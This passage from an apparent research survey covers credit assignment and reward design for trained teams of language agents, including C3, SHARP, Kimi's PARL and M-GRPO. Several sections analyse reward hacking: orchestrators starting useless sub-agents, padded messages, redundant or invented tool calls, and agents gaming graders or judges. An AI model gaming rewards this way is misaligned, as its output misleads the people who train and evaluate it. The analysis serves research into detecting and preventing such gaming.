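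Both rules assume that an incomplete team has a meaningful score. That is reasonable for a coder without a planner, but a tester without a coder has nothing to test, so someone has to decide how to score it. For a team of $n$ agents, difference rewards require the full team's result and $n$ more, each with one agent removed. Exact Shapley values require a result for every non-empty subteam, including the full team, which makes $2^n - 1$. With two agents, either rule needs three results, but with ten agents, difference rewards need 11 and Shapley values need 1,023. Because language agents sample their text, each result should be an average over several rollouts. Methods for language agents are therefore designed to estimate these rewards with less computation.

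### Learned critics

One way to avoid extra rollouts is to train a critic to predict returns. In a follow-up to MAGRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, tried two versions. CoLLM-CC has one central critic, which estimates the team's expected return $V(\mathbf{h}_t)$ from all agents' histories. CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic, which receives only that agent's history. With the central critic, the advantage at turn $t$ is

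$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{h}_t)$$

If the central critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during a turn that brings no reward, then without discounting every agent gets +0.3 for that turn. The critic therefore assigns credit to each turn separately, but gives all agents the same credit within a turn.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with MAGRPO on writing, coding and Minecraft, a building game. Each figure is an average over five runs. The writing figures are returns, the coding figure is the share of tests passed, and the Minecraft figures measure how much the finished building overlaps with the specified one.

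| Task | MAGRPO | Critic for each agent | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 93.5% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Expanding abstracts | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Coding, two turns | 74.3% | 59.1% | 75.2% |
| Minecraft lettering, four turns | 50.6% | 44.6% | 68.5% |
| Minecraft house, four turns | 50.9% | 46.8% | 52.7% |

On writing and coding, the central critic's final performance was almost no better than MAGRPO's, but on coding it stabilised after about 2,000 time steps instead of 5,000. The separate critics did badly on coding and in Minecraft, where each had to predict returns that depended on changing partners it could not observe.

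The central critic's clear win is on the lettering task, partly because MAGRPO needs so many samples. To compare $K$ joint responses at every turn of a rollout with $H$ turns, $n$ agents must produce $nK(K^H-1)/(K-1)$ responses. For two agents and four turns, that is 680 responses with $K=4$ and 60 with $K=2$. Liu and colleagues therefore used $K=2$ in Minecraft, which made MAGRPO's updates noisier. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) train agents using estimates of contextual information that the agents can't observe directly. They report improvements over simpler actor-critic methods, mostly on tasks with several turns.

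Some older critics divided credit among agents. COMA, a method from 2018, compared the critic's estimate for an agent's chosen action with the average over all the actions it could have taken. This works when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, but not when it writes free text.

### Replaying a single message

Text does have one advantage over a physical environment: a team that communicates only through recorded text can be restarted from any point. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this in a method called C3. It works as follows:

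1. The team completes a run, and the software records everything that each agent read and wrote.
2. The procedure goes back to one message and samples several alternatives from the same agent with the same input.
3. For each alternative, the agents that act later finish the task again, usually several times.
4. The advantage of an alternative is its average return minus the average return of the other alternatives.

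With $n$ alternatives and equally many continuations of each, the last step is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat{Q}_k$$

where $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average return of alternative $j$. In the main training experiment, a reasoner writes two plans for a mathematics problem, and an actor writes four solutions for each plan. Suppose three solutions based on the first plan are right and one based on the second. The plans then get +0.5 and −0.5. The procedure compares each solution only with the other three for the same plan, so a correct solution to the first plan gets +0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. An actor is no longer penalised for receiving a poor plan. This tree also requires only ten messages, while eight independent runs require 16.

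Unlike AT-GRPO, which continues only from the best response at each turn, C3 continues from every alternative and needs no score before the end.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the credit itself was accurate, which few studies do. Using an untrained Qwen3-4B team, they estimated the value of each alternative from 16 fresh continuations and took these estimates as the reference. C3's rankings, based on four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same rollouts reached only 0.29, and training it on up to four times as many rollouts did not close the gap.

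They then trained the two-agent team with five runs per method and a limit of 512 tokens per response:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (multi-agent PPO with a central critic) | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

Nearly all of the gain is on MATH500. The token limit is tight for problems that hard, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer more briefly. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks, and MAPPO improved on it by 1.2. In this setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, and MAGRPO became unstable late in training.

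C3's estimates are unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. A web page that has changed since the first run, or a memory that the software did not save, breaks the guarantee. And an unbiased estimate can still be useless. If $B$ is the number of continuations spent on one message and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the return after it, the noise in each advantage has variance

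$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

This formula does not include the number of agents, but in practice that number affects how reliable the estimates are. Chen and colleagues measured reliability by splitting the continuations into two halves and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives for the first message in the same order. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubled, while the variance due to real differences between the alternatives fell to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier value. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of words hardly affected the result, so there was almost no credit to measure.

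Of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, only C3 explicitly estimated the counterfactual value of individual messages.

### Removing an agent

Removing an agent altogether takes fewer reruns. Li, Tian and colleagues do this for a team in which one agent thinks and another solves. They credit the thinker with the team's result minus the result without the thinker. They report that this often improves mathematical reasoning, but that the gains vary across models and datasets.

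Chen and colleagues object that deleting a message gives the next agent an input it would not normally receive. The comparison then measures the value of the agent's presence, not whether this message was better than another it could have sent. The alternative messages are still ranked correctly, but the credit for each is shifted by the same amount, and extra rollouts do not remove the shift. This matters most when a method compares credit across agents.

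*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies removal to a planner that sends subtasks to workers, who search the web or run code. All roles share one Qwen3-8B model. The method, SHARP, gives each worker a weighted sum of three rewards: 0.9 times the team's result, 0.9 times the worker's own credit, and 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. To find a worker's credit, SHARP hides that worker's output and has the planner answer again. In one recorded case, the question was what share of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. The planner correctly answered 92% with the worker's search result but guessed 85% without it, so the worker's credit was 1. The planner receives a reward proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0.

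SHARP credits each worker with a difference reward, although the method is named after Shapley values. Two workers who find the same fact therefore both get 0 credit, as in the example of the two searchers.

SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, which gives the whole team the same reward, averaged 30.8, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9. On MuSiQue, the only one of the four used in training, the score was 47.0 without individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. The MuSiQue test set has 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions.

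Computing credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Judging by the credits, most delegation achieved little. After training, removing a worker changed nothing in 83% of cases, turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13%, and turned a wrong answer into a right one in 4%.

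### Credit stated in words

A language model can also read the record of a rollout and explain which agents helped. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) changes the agents' prompts and leaves their weights fixed. A critic model reads a complete rollout and writes a comment on how each agent's actions affected the outcome. In a cooking game, it might write that one cook blocked the other's way to the counter. Another model call turns each comment into a proposed change to that agent's prompt. Further calls merge the proposals from several rollouts and rewrite the prompt.

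Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for language tasks and GPT-4o-mini for games, both now old models. After five rounds, LangMARL scored higher than all seven comparison methods on every task, though sometimes narrowly. It reached 73.2% on HumanEval, against 70.1% for the best alternative. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it reached 60.2%, against 59.1%. The margin was wider in Pistonball, a game in which up to 20 pistons move a ball together. With 20 pistons, LangMARL's average reward was 22.9, against 14.3 for the best alternative.

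These methods differ in more than how they assign credit, so better evidence comes from a variant of LangMARL that gave all agents the same feedback about the team. It did worse in both games. Written critiques save compute because they require no reruns, and a person can read them. But the critic's explanations are guesses about causes, and Yao and colleagues did not test them by replaying rollouts with the blamed action changed, as C3 would.

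### Three credit rules on the same task

In an experiment by He, Cai and colleagues (2026, *Recursive Collective Intelligence*), the credit rule determined whether training helped the group at all. Agents searched software documentation for 20 planted contradictions and could read one another's messages on a shared board. The group's answer was every pair of passages that any member reported as contradictory. It was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of planted pairs that the group found).

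A small example from He and colleagues shows how the rules differ. It uses a simpler score for a task with four contradictions. Each correct pair adds 0.25 and each wrong pair subtracts 0.0625. The group reports two correct pairs and four wrong ones, so it scores 0.25.

| Member | Reports | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two correct pairs | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
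| 2 | One of the same correct pairs and a wrong one | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Three wrong pairs | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

When each member is rewarded for its own success, members 1 and 2 both receive full credit for the same discovery. The team reward also goes to member 3, which contributed only errors. Shapley credit splits the credit for the discovery between members 1 and 2, and penalizes each error only in the reward of the member that made it.

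In the experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B agents in groups of four for 40 steps under each rule. They then tested groups of four and eight on 16 new collections of documents:

| Training | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
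| Team reward | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

The agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when tested alone. But groups of these agents scored below untrained groups, and with eight agents the F1 fell by almost half, which tests of individual agents would not have shown.

The arithmetic of F1 explains how both can be true. If a list has $r$ reported pairs, of which $h$ are correct, and there are $t$ contradictions to find, its F1 is $2h/(r+t)$. Adding a pair that is correct with probability $q$ raises the expected F1 exactly when

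$$q > \frac{h}{r+t} = \frac{\text{F1}}{2}$$

Suppose an agent has reported three pairs, one of them correct. Its own F1 is 0.087, and another guess raises it on average if the guess has more than about a 4% chance of being right. If the group has reported ten pairs, four of them correct, its F1 is 0.267 and the threshold is about 13%. On average, a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore raises the agent's own score and lowers the group's. Groups of agents that are each rewarded for their own F1 submit long lists of poor guesses. In another run, He and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own recall, which a wrong guess never reduces. The number of reported pairs rose from 0.8 to 36 per run, and precision fell from 34% to 5%.

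He and colleagues use the same calculation to explain the poor precision under the team reward, but it fits that case less well. An agent rewarded with the group's F1 faces the group's threshold, which is the correct one. Noise seems a more likely cause, since an agent's bad guesses earn a positive advantage whenever its partners do well.

Shapley credit took little computation here because the procedure could score every subgroup by combining the lists its members had already submitted. This assumes that each member would have reported the same pairs without the others' messages, which is doubtful when everyone reads the same board. He and colleagues partly allow for this by passing half of each positive share to the members whose messages the agent cited. They also mix in some of the team's reward. With eight agents, the Shapley-trained group was only 0.6 points better than the untrained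 one, so in larger groups the main benefit was avoiding the harm the other rules caused. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task, on which errors are easy to trace to the agents that made them.

### The case for an undivided reward

None of this proves that teams generally need divided credit. An undivided reward is noisy but unbiased. On average, the update moves every agent towards a better team result, and a larger batch reduces the noise. In the idle tester's case, the right lesson was already more common than the wrong one. With an undivided reward, designers also don't have to write a separate one for each agent, which is why Liu and colleagues chose it for MAGRPO.

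The case is stronger when all roles use the same model, because the joint rollout is then in effect one long rollout of a single policy. Giving the tester credit for the coder's work becomes the same kind of error as giving a single agent credit for a useless step in a successful solution. GRPO works despite routinely making that error.

Some past results also support leaving the team reward undivided. On the StarCraft tasks, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO competed strongly with methods built to divide credit, even though both gave all agents the same team reward. Among language agents, Avalon-M1 was trained successfully on a game of hidden roles with undivided credit. MAGRPO, with only four samples per group, nearly matched the central critic on writing and coding, and neither method divided credit among agents. The gain from per-agent normalisation in Dr. MAS also suggests that a badly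 placed baseline causes some of the trouble that people blame on the shared reward.

This position is weakest for teams with many agents. If each agent adds an equal and independent amount of randomness to the return, a team of ten needs about ten times as many rollouts as a single agent to learn equally precisely from any one agent's choices. Developers struggle to run large batches of long joint rollouts. But C3's results for the ten-agent chain suggest that dividing credit also becomes difficult at that size.

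To decide between the views, researchers would have to train with and without individual credit using the same total computation, and vary the batch size, the number of agents and whether they share weights. The existing comparisons don't do this. SHARP takes almost twice as long per batch as training without individual credit, and that time could have been used for more ordinary rollouts. Chen and colleagues gave C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO the same number of rollouts, but tested only eight per problem. If noise is the only problem with the undivided reward, it should work as well as individual credit once batches are large enough, and larger teams should need larger batches.

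The contradiction search would be a good place to try this. If noise causes the team reward's low precision, training with, say, 64 rollouts per question instead of eight should bring precision much closer to the level reached with Shapley credit. If precision stayed near 15% regardless of the number of rollouts, the defenders of undivided credit would need another explanation.

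## Rewards for delegating and for working in parallel

Credit rules such as difference rewards take the list of agents as given, but an orchestrator creates that list itself. Starting a sub-agent is one of its actions, so the team's size and make-up depend on its policy and can differ between attempts at the same task. Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give each subtask to, what to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

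It is hard to assign credit for the decision to delegate. If the orchestrator delegates a search and the team succeeds, the rollout doesn't show what would have happened if the orchestrator had searched by itself. Hiding the sub-agent's output afterwards, as SHARP does, doesn't show this either, because an orchestrator that hadn't delegated would have used the time for other steps.

Comparing several rollouts of one task helps train delegation only while some of them delegate and others don't. Suppose an untrained orchestrator delegates in one rollout out of ten, but splits tasks so badly that those rollouts usually fail. Training then makes delegation rarer. When 10% of rollouts delegate, 43% of groups of eight contain no delegation, and when 2% do, 85% of groups contain none. The policy soon has almost no chance to learn that good delegation would raise its reward. Moonshot calls this outcome,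 in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone, serial collapse.

### Kimi's reward for parallel work

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Moonshot's remedy, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). This version of the model could run up to 100 sub-agents. The sub-agents are copies of fixed earlier checkpoints, and training updates only the orchestrator. A sub-agent's output is treated as an observation, like the output of a search engine.

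Freezing the sub-agents while the orchestrator learns turns a multi-agent problem into a single-agent one. It removes most of the non-stationarity and prevents the sub-agents from learning to free-ride. Moonshot also wanted to avoid dividing credit, since a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs. However, frozen sub-agents never learn to write reports that are more useful to the orchestrator. To save computation, Moonshot starts with small sub-agents and switches to larger ones later.

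The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result of the task. The second term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards starting sub-agents, to prevent serial collapse. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism and treats as reward hacking. The third term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. The weights on $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ fall to zero during training, so that in the end only the task result counts.

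The finishing bonus is a weak safeguard because an orchestrator could collect both bonuses by giving sub-agents easy but pointless subtasks. Fading the bonuses out removes the incentive to do this but doesn't penalise the habit. If useless sub-agents don't affect the result, the task reward alone gives the orchestrator no reason to stop creating them.

Moonshot also limits how long a rollout may take, and counts its length in critical steps:

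$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Bigr)$$

In each stage $t$, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 lowers the count to 21. Adding fifty sub-agents that take five steps each to the original three leaves the count at 41, although the total work rises from 63 steps to 313. The limit therefore rewards dividing the work evenly, but it doesn't penalize useless sub-agents as long as they aren't the slowest.

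The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to work in parallel, though the prompts don't tell it to. Moonshot wrote tasks that require many independent searches or reading many long documents, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within the limit.

*E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator with frozen sub-agents, but its reward includes a penalty for running them and a score for whether the orchestrator's plans are complete and executable. It branches rollouts at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the alternatives, which shows what would have happened if the orchestrator had decided differently.

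### What Kimi's results establish

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. These gains are large, but they come from comparing a team with a single agent, not an orchestrator trained with PARL with an untrained one. Context management also explains part of the BrowseComp gain. A single K2.5 agent that discards its history when its context fills up scored 74.9%, which closes 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap. Sub-agents bring a similar benefit, since each works in a fresh context and returns only its findings.

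Moonshot plots accuracy and the level of parallelism rising together during training. This fits its account of PARL but doesn't show which reward term caused the increases. The main text of the report omits the two weights, the schedule on which they fade, the exact definitions of the bonuses, and how often spurious parallelism occurred. It also includes no run with one of the bonuses removed. Zhang considers PARL the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but concludes that Moonshot has published too little for others to reproduce it.

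*SwarmBench* (2026) independently tests whether parallel work saves time. It separately measures the average number of sub-agents running at once and the speed-up, which is the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once of any model tested, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Waiting, repeated work or a poor division of the task could each explain this, so the result doesn't prove that K2.5 learned to start useless sub-agents.

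### DeepSeek's bonus for collaboration

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a team mode whose training reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for latency. In this mode, a lead agent starts named teammates, which share one copy of the code, send one another messages and keep a common task board. Each teammate begins with either no history or a copy of the lead's.

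DeepSeek calculates the latency from a graph of the rollout's events instead of timing the whole run. The graph has a link wherever one event has to wait for another. Each event's duration is the time its tokens would take at a fixed speed, plus the measured running time of any tools. The latency is the total duration along the longest path through the graph. Suppose the lead plans for 20 seconds, two teammates work in parallel for 100 and 160 seconds, and the lead then takes 30 seconds to merge their code. The latency is 210 seconds. If the second teammate has to wait for the first one's message before starting, the latency rises to 310 seconds. Because the token speeds are fixed, a busy server has little effect on the reward.

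Unlike Kimi's critical steps, this measure counts tokens, so a long-winded message on the longest path lowers the reward. A long-winded message elsewhere doesn't, and it may still earn the bonus if the bonus depends on the number of messages. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it calculates the bonus, how it weights the three terms, or whether the bonus shrinks during training.

DeepSeek's test results are preliminary. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, where agents have to write whole programs, the team passed at least 95% of the hidden tests in 13.6% of attempts after one hour, compared with 12.8% for a single agent. After eight hours, the team's share was 30.0% and the single agent's was 20.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of software tasks, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours and the single agent scored 28.2%. Both had the same amount of time but not the same number of tokens, and DeepSeek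 compared the best team setup it had observed with its best single-agent baseline. It didn't report results for a team trained without the collaboration bonus.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a separate test of the same model, which compared teams of ten agents with ten agents working independently, keeping the best result in each case. The teams did better on three of eight tasks, tied on three, and did worse on two, though on one of those two the independent agents' lead disappeared once both sides reached the maximum score. How much the model gains from working as a team seems to depend heavily on the task.

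### Training the sub-agents as well

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains both levels, unlike Moonshot. In its method, M-GRPO, a main agent plans and writes the final answer, and a sub-agent with separate weights searches the web. The main agent gets no bonus for delegating, but it has no search tools, so it can hardly work alone on questions that need the web.

The two agents act different numbers of times. In one rollout the main agent may call the sub-agent twice, in another ten times, whereas training runs most efficiently on batches of a fixed size. M-GRPO aligns the rollouts in four steps:

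1. The team attempts each question eight times.
2. The designers choose a number of calls that about 99% of rollouts don't exceed, in this case eight.
3. If a rollout has fewer calls, the procedure copies randomly chosen ones until there are eight. If it has more, it drops some at random.
4. It calculates the main agent's advantages from the eight final answers, and the sub-agent's from the resulting 64 reports.

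Every rollout now has equal weight in the sub-agent's update, so a call from a rollout with two calls counts about four times as much as one from a rollout with eight. The 64 reports also answer different subtasks, so the baseline has the weakness that AT-GRPO was designed to remove. A sub-agent may beat the average because it was asked to look up an easy date.

The main agent gets 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The sub-agent gets 0.1 for format, 0.4 if the main agent's answer is correct, and up to 0.5 from a language model that grades its work on the subtask. Invalid formatting brings either agent's reward to zero. A well-formatted report graded 0.8 out of 1 earns the sub-agent 0.9 if the team succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, so the sub-agent still gets some reward for good work when the main agent makes a mistake. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4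 and 0.5 weights crucial, but they don't report runs with other weights.

All agents started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Hong and colleagues first trained them on easy questions, mainly to teach the output format, and then on harder ones in a second stage. Throughout the second stage, training both agents gave better results on three web-research benchmarks than training only the main agent. In the training curves, both teams earned higher rewards than a single agent with the sub-agent's tools. The size of the gains is hard to judge because the results appear only as curves, with each benchmark point averaged over three test runs. The team of agents also trained on twice as many GPUs as the single agent (64 versus 32).

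In another comparison, training with aligned rollouts did better than an earlier version without alignment. The earlier version also differed in that it learned from rollouts produced by outdated weights, so the gain may not come from copying and dropping calls.

These results are evidence against freezing sub-agents as a general rule, at least for a team with one kind of sub-agent. They don't rule out the instability that Moonshot worries about with a hundred sub-agents. M-GRPO also depends on a grader for half of the sub-agent's reward, and an agent can learn to raise a grader's score without doing better work.

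### How agents can game the added rewards

Zhang sorts the rewards used for language-agent teams into eight families, each with its own typical weakness:

| What the reward is for | Main way to game it, or main risk |
|---|---|
| The team's result | Leaving the work to others |
| One agent's own result | Concentrating on easily solved subtasks |
| Doing a particular role well | Standards that don't fit together across roles |
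| Each step of the work | Adding steps |
| Using tools | Redundant calls, or invented successes |
| Winning a debate or satisfying a judge | Longer messages, or a judge that shares the agent's errors |
| Delegation and parallel work | Useless sub-agents |
| A weighted mixture of these | One term drowning out the others |

Mixtures are the most common family in Zhang's collection, with 15 works, compared with ten that use only the team's result. The designers chose the weights by hand in every mixture.

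How often agents exploit these weaknesses is much less clear. Zhang writes that published work has reported all the main forms of gaming and directly measured at least two, but doesn't identify the two. The best evidence of useless sub-agents is Moonshot's description, which gives no frequency. Moonshot defines Kimi's parallel bonus as a reward for starting sub-agents, which is easy to do. Zhang instead describes it as a reward for real speed-up, which would be fairly hard to game. SHARP found that removing a worker usually changed nothing, but this measures redundancy rather than gaming, because SHARP gave no bonus for delegating.

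Rewarding each message or tool call plausibly encourages padded messages and redundant calls in the same way, since more of them earn more reward. Zhang reports padding in debate systems but gives no rates. The nearest measured case is the contradiction search by He and colleagues, where agents rewarded for their own recall reported far more pairs, nearly all of them wrong. That reward was for an agent's own success, but the result shows how quickly a policy can inflate its output when errors aren't penalised. The usual remedy for tool calls is to reward them only when the task succeeds, which removes the reward for useless calls in failed attempts but not in successful ones.

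That judges drift along with the agents they judge is closer to conjecture. If both are versions of one model and both keep training, they may come to make the same mistakes, and the judge's score then carries little information. A frozen judge, which is no longer trained, can't drift, but agents can still learn to write text that it scores too highly. One safeguard is to tie the judge to something outside language models. *CriticLean*, which Zhang cites, trains a critic using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

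Zhang also suggests that richer rewards may produce smaller gains because they give agents more to exploit, but presents this as a hypothesis because the studies use different tasks and baselines. A direct test would train the same team several times with different weights on a bonus, and record the task result and how often removing a sub-agent, message or tool call changes that result. If the bonus causes gaming, a larger weight should produce more actions that can be removed without changing the result.

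### Deciding when to stop

Zhang found no work that explicitly trains the last of the orchestrator's five decisions, when to stop. The systems in the works Zhang reviewed stop after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check accepts the answer. Zhang selected the 84 works by hand, in a search that ended on 4 May 2026, and doesn't claim that the collection is complete. It includes benchmarks, safety studies and older methods that train no language agents, and only 51 of the works are mainly about teams of language models. The finding is therefore evidence of a gap in the better-known research, but it doesn't prove that nobody has trained this decision.

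The finding also depends on what counts as training the decision to stop. Hong and colleagues list stopping among their agents' actions, so the reward for a correct answer already influences when the agents stop. But M-GRPO has no penalty for continuing. If another round of searches would raise the chance of success from 80% to 83%, an agent rewarded only for correctness should run it. With a penalty of 0.05 per round, the agent should stop. DeepSeek's latency penalty, published four months after Zhang's search ended, similarly lowers the reward for any further work that lengthens the longest path, although DeepSeek presents it as a way to improve coordination.

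## Why a high team reward does not show cooperation

Designers choose rewards and credit rules to make agents work well together, but a high return is not evidence that the agents did, so researchers examine what the agents do. The claim that we should judge a team by its behaviour as well as its reward is easily confused with the claim that we should judge it by its behaviour alone.

Most papers argue only that reward and behaviour both matter. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) concludes that behavioural measures must accompany reward, an approach it traces to Leibo and colleagues (2017). *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents in an online role-playing game. It reports how often a team succeeds and what share of the team's actions contributed to the success. A failed attempt counts as zero on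 both measures.

Judging a team by its behaviour instead of its reward is much harder to defend, because agents can interact constantly and achieve nothing. Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) examined several kinds of agent built for this game, all of them small conventional networks. When one kind, HSP, played with a copy of itself, the pair averaged 12.3 exchanges that didn't help to produce a soup and only 1.8 that did. This pair would score highly on a measure that counted exchanges and ignored deliveries.

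### The argument and its premises

We should look at a team's behaviour because we can't tell from the return alone which behaviour it has learned. Different joint behaviours can earn the same return, and training selects behaviour by its return.

Different behaviours can earn equal returns. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes a ring-shaped kitchen in which two cooks do equally well whether both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The cooks coordinate in either case, so Biswas and colleagues give a clearer example of equal rewards with unequal cooperation. HSP and another kind of agent, COLE, each earned a reward of 120 when paired with a copy of itself. The COLE pair had 10.2 helpful exchanges and the HSP pair had 1.8, where a helpful exchange is one in which a cook's action made possible a later action by the other that led to a soup.

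In one kitchen layout, cooks can pass onions over a counter or carry them round it. In another, Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone, so a pair must exchange items to earn any reward. For teams of one person and one agent, the correlation between reward and helpful exchanges was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in the layout where passing was optional. Reward therefore accounted for about 66% of the variation in helpful exchanges in Forced Coordination and about 4% in the other layout.

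Equal returns are also less of a problem near the best possible score. In a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is closer to the onions and the other to the serving window. According to *ROTATE* (2025), the best team has one cook load the pots and the other deliver the soups. A team with the maximum return must therefore be sharing the work. This inference requires knowing the maximum return, which is unknown for most language tasks.

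The premise about training follows from how GRPO calculates the advantage. Suppose one cook does everything in one joint rollout, both cooks work in another, and each rollout produces five soups. GRPO gives every action in both rollouts the same advantage, so which behaviour the agents learn depends on what the starting policy tends to do, and on luck. Working alone is easier to learn at first, because a cook who puts an onion on the counter gains nothing until the partner has learned to pick it up. Biswas and colleagues give this as a reason why agents often settle into working separately.

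*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows the part luck plays. It trained five policies separately on a later version of Overcooked, each playing with copies of itself. When it paired policies from different runs, they were either highly compatible or incompatible, although the training method was the same.

Besides the task's return, the training objective may include a penalty for using tokens or for drifting from the original model. Neither penalty favours cooperation, and the token penalty favours idleness.

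So the conclusion holds, but how much a return reveals varies greatly between tasks. It depends on how likely the team would be to earn the same return without cooperating. If $C$ means that the team cooperates and $r$ is the observed return, then

$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid r)}{\Pr(\text{not } C \mid r)} = \frac{\Pr(C)}{\Pr(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{\Pr(r \mid C)}{\Pr(r \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose that half of all trained teams cooperate and the other half rely on a single worker, and that 90% of the cooperative teams deliver at least four soups. If 60% of single-worker teams also deliver four, then a team that does so has a 60% chance of being cooperative, only slightly above the initial 50%. If only 5% of single-worker teams deliver four, the chance is 95%. In Forced Coordination the figure is 0% because one cook cannot deliver a soup alone, so even one delivery proves that the cooks handed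 something over.

A low return also does not show that cooperation is absent. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *COOP²* that a team can fail despite partly effective cooperation if it misses one specific requirement. For example, four agents might agree on a plan and reach a heavy object together, but still fail because one lifts a moment too late.

### An experiment with small language models

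Mao and Perrault applied these ideas to trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used three games:

- In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard for 150 steps. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing directly.
- In Overcooked, two cooks play for 400 steps. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook's half of the kitchen has everything needed for a soup. In Forced Coordination one half has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window.
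- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches for 400 steps. A patch regrows only while at least one apple is left on it.

Small models play these games very badly when they have to choose every step and turn. In Cleanup, an untrained Qwen3-4B agent facing west was told that the only dirt was to the north, and it fired its cleaning beam into the sand. It chose the beam in 95.8% of its decisions. Reinforcement learning on these moves raised the share to 98.4%, because training can only reinforce actions that the agent tries.

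The remedy was a menu of options, which are short tasks such as "clean the dirt at (4, 5)". Mao and Perrault built and used the menus as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the game's source code and drafts a library of options. Each comes with a test of whether it had its intended effect.
2. Agents that choose at random play thousands of episodes, and the software records which options fail and in what circumstances.
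3. An algorithm adopts a filter if it would have hidden at least five failures and not one success. One such filter hides "start cooking" when the pot is empty.
4. At each decision, the agent receives a description of its surroundings and a lettered list of the options that remain. It answers with a letter, and a path planner works out the moves.

The filters do not depend on reward, so they remove useless choices without favouring a particular strategy. All agents use the same frozen model, and each has its own adapter. The team attempts the game four or six times per round, and every agent gets the same normalised advantage, as in MAGRPO.

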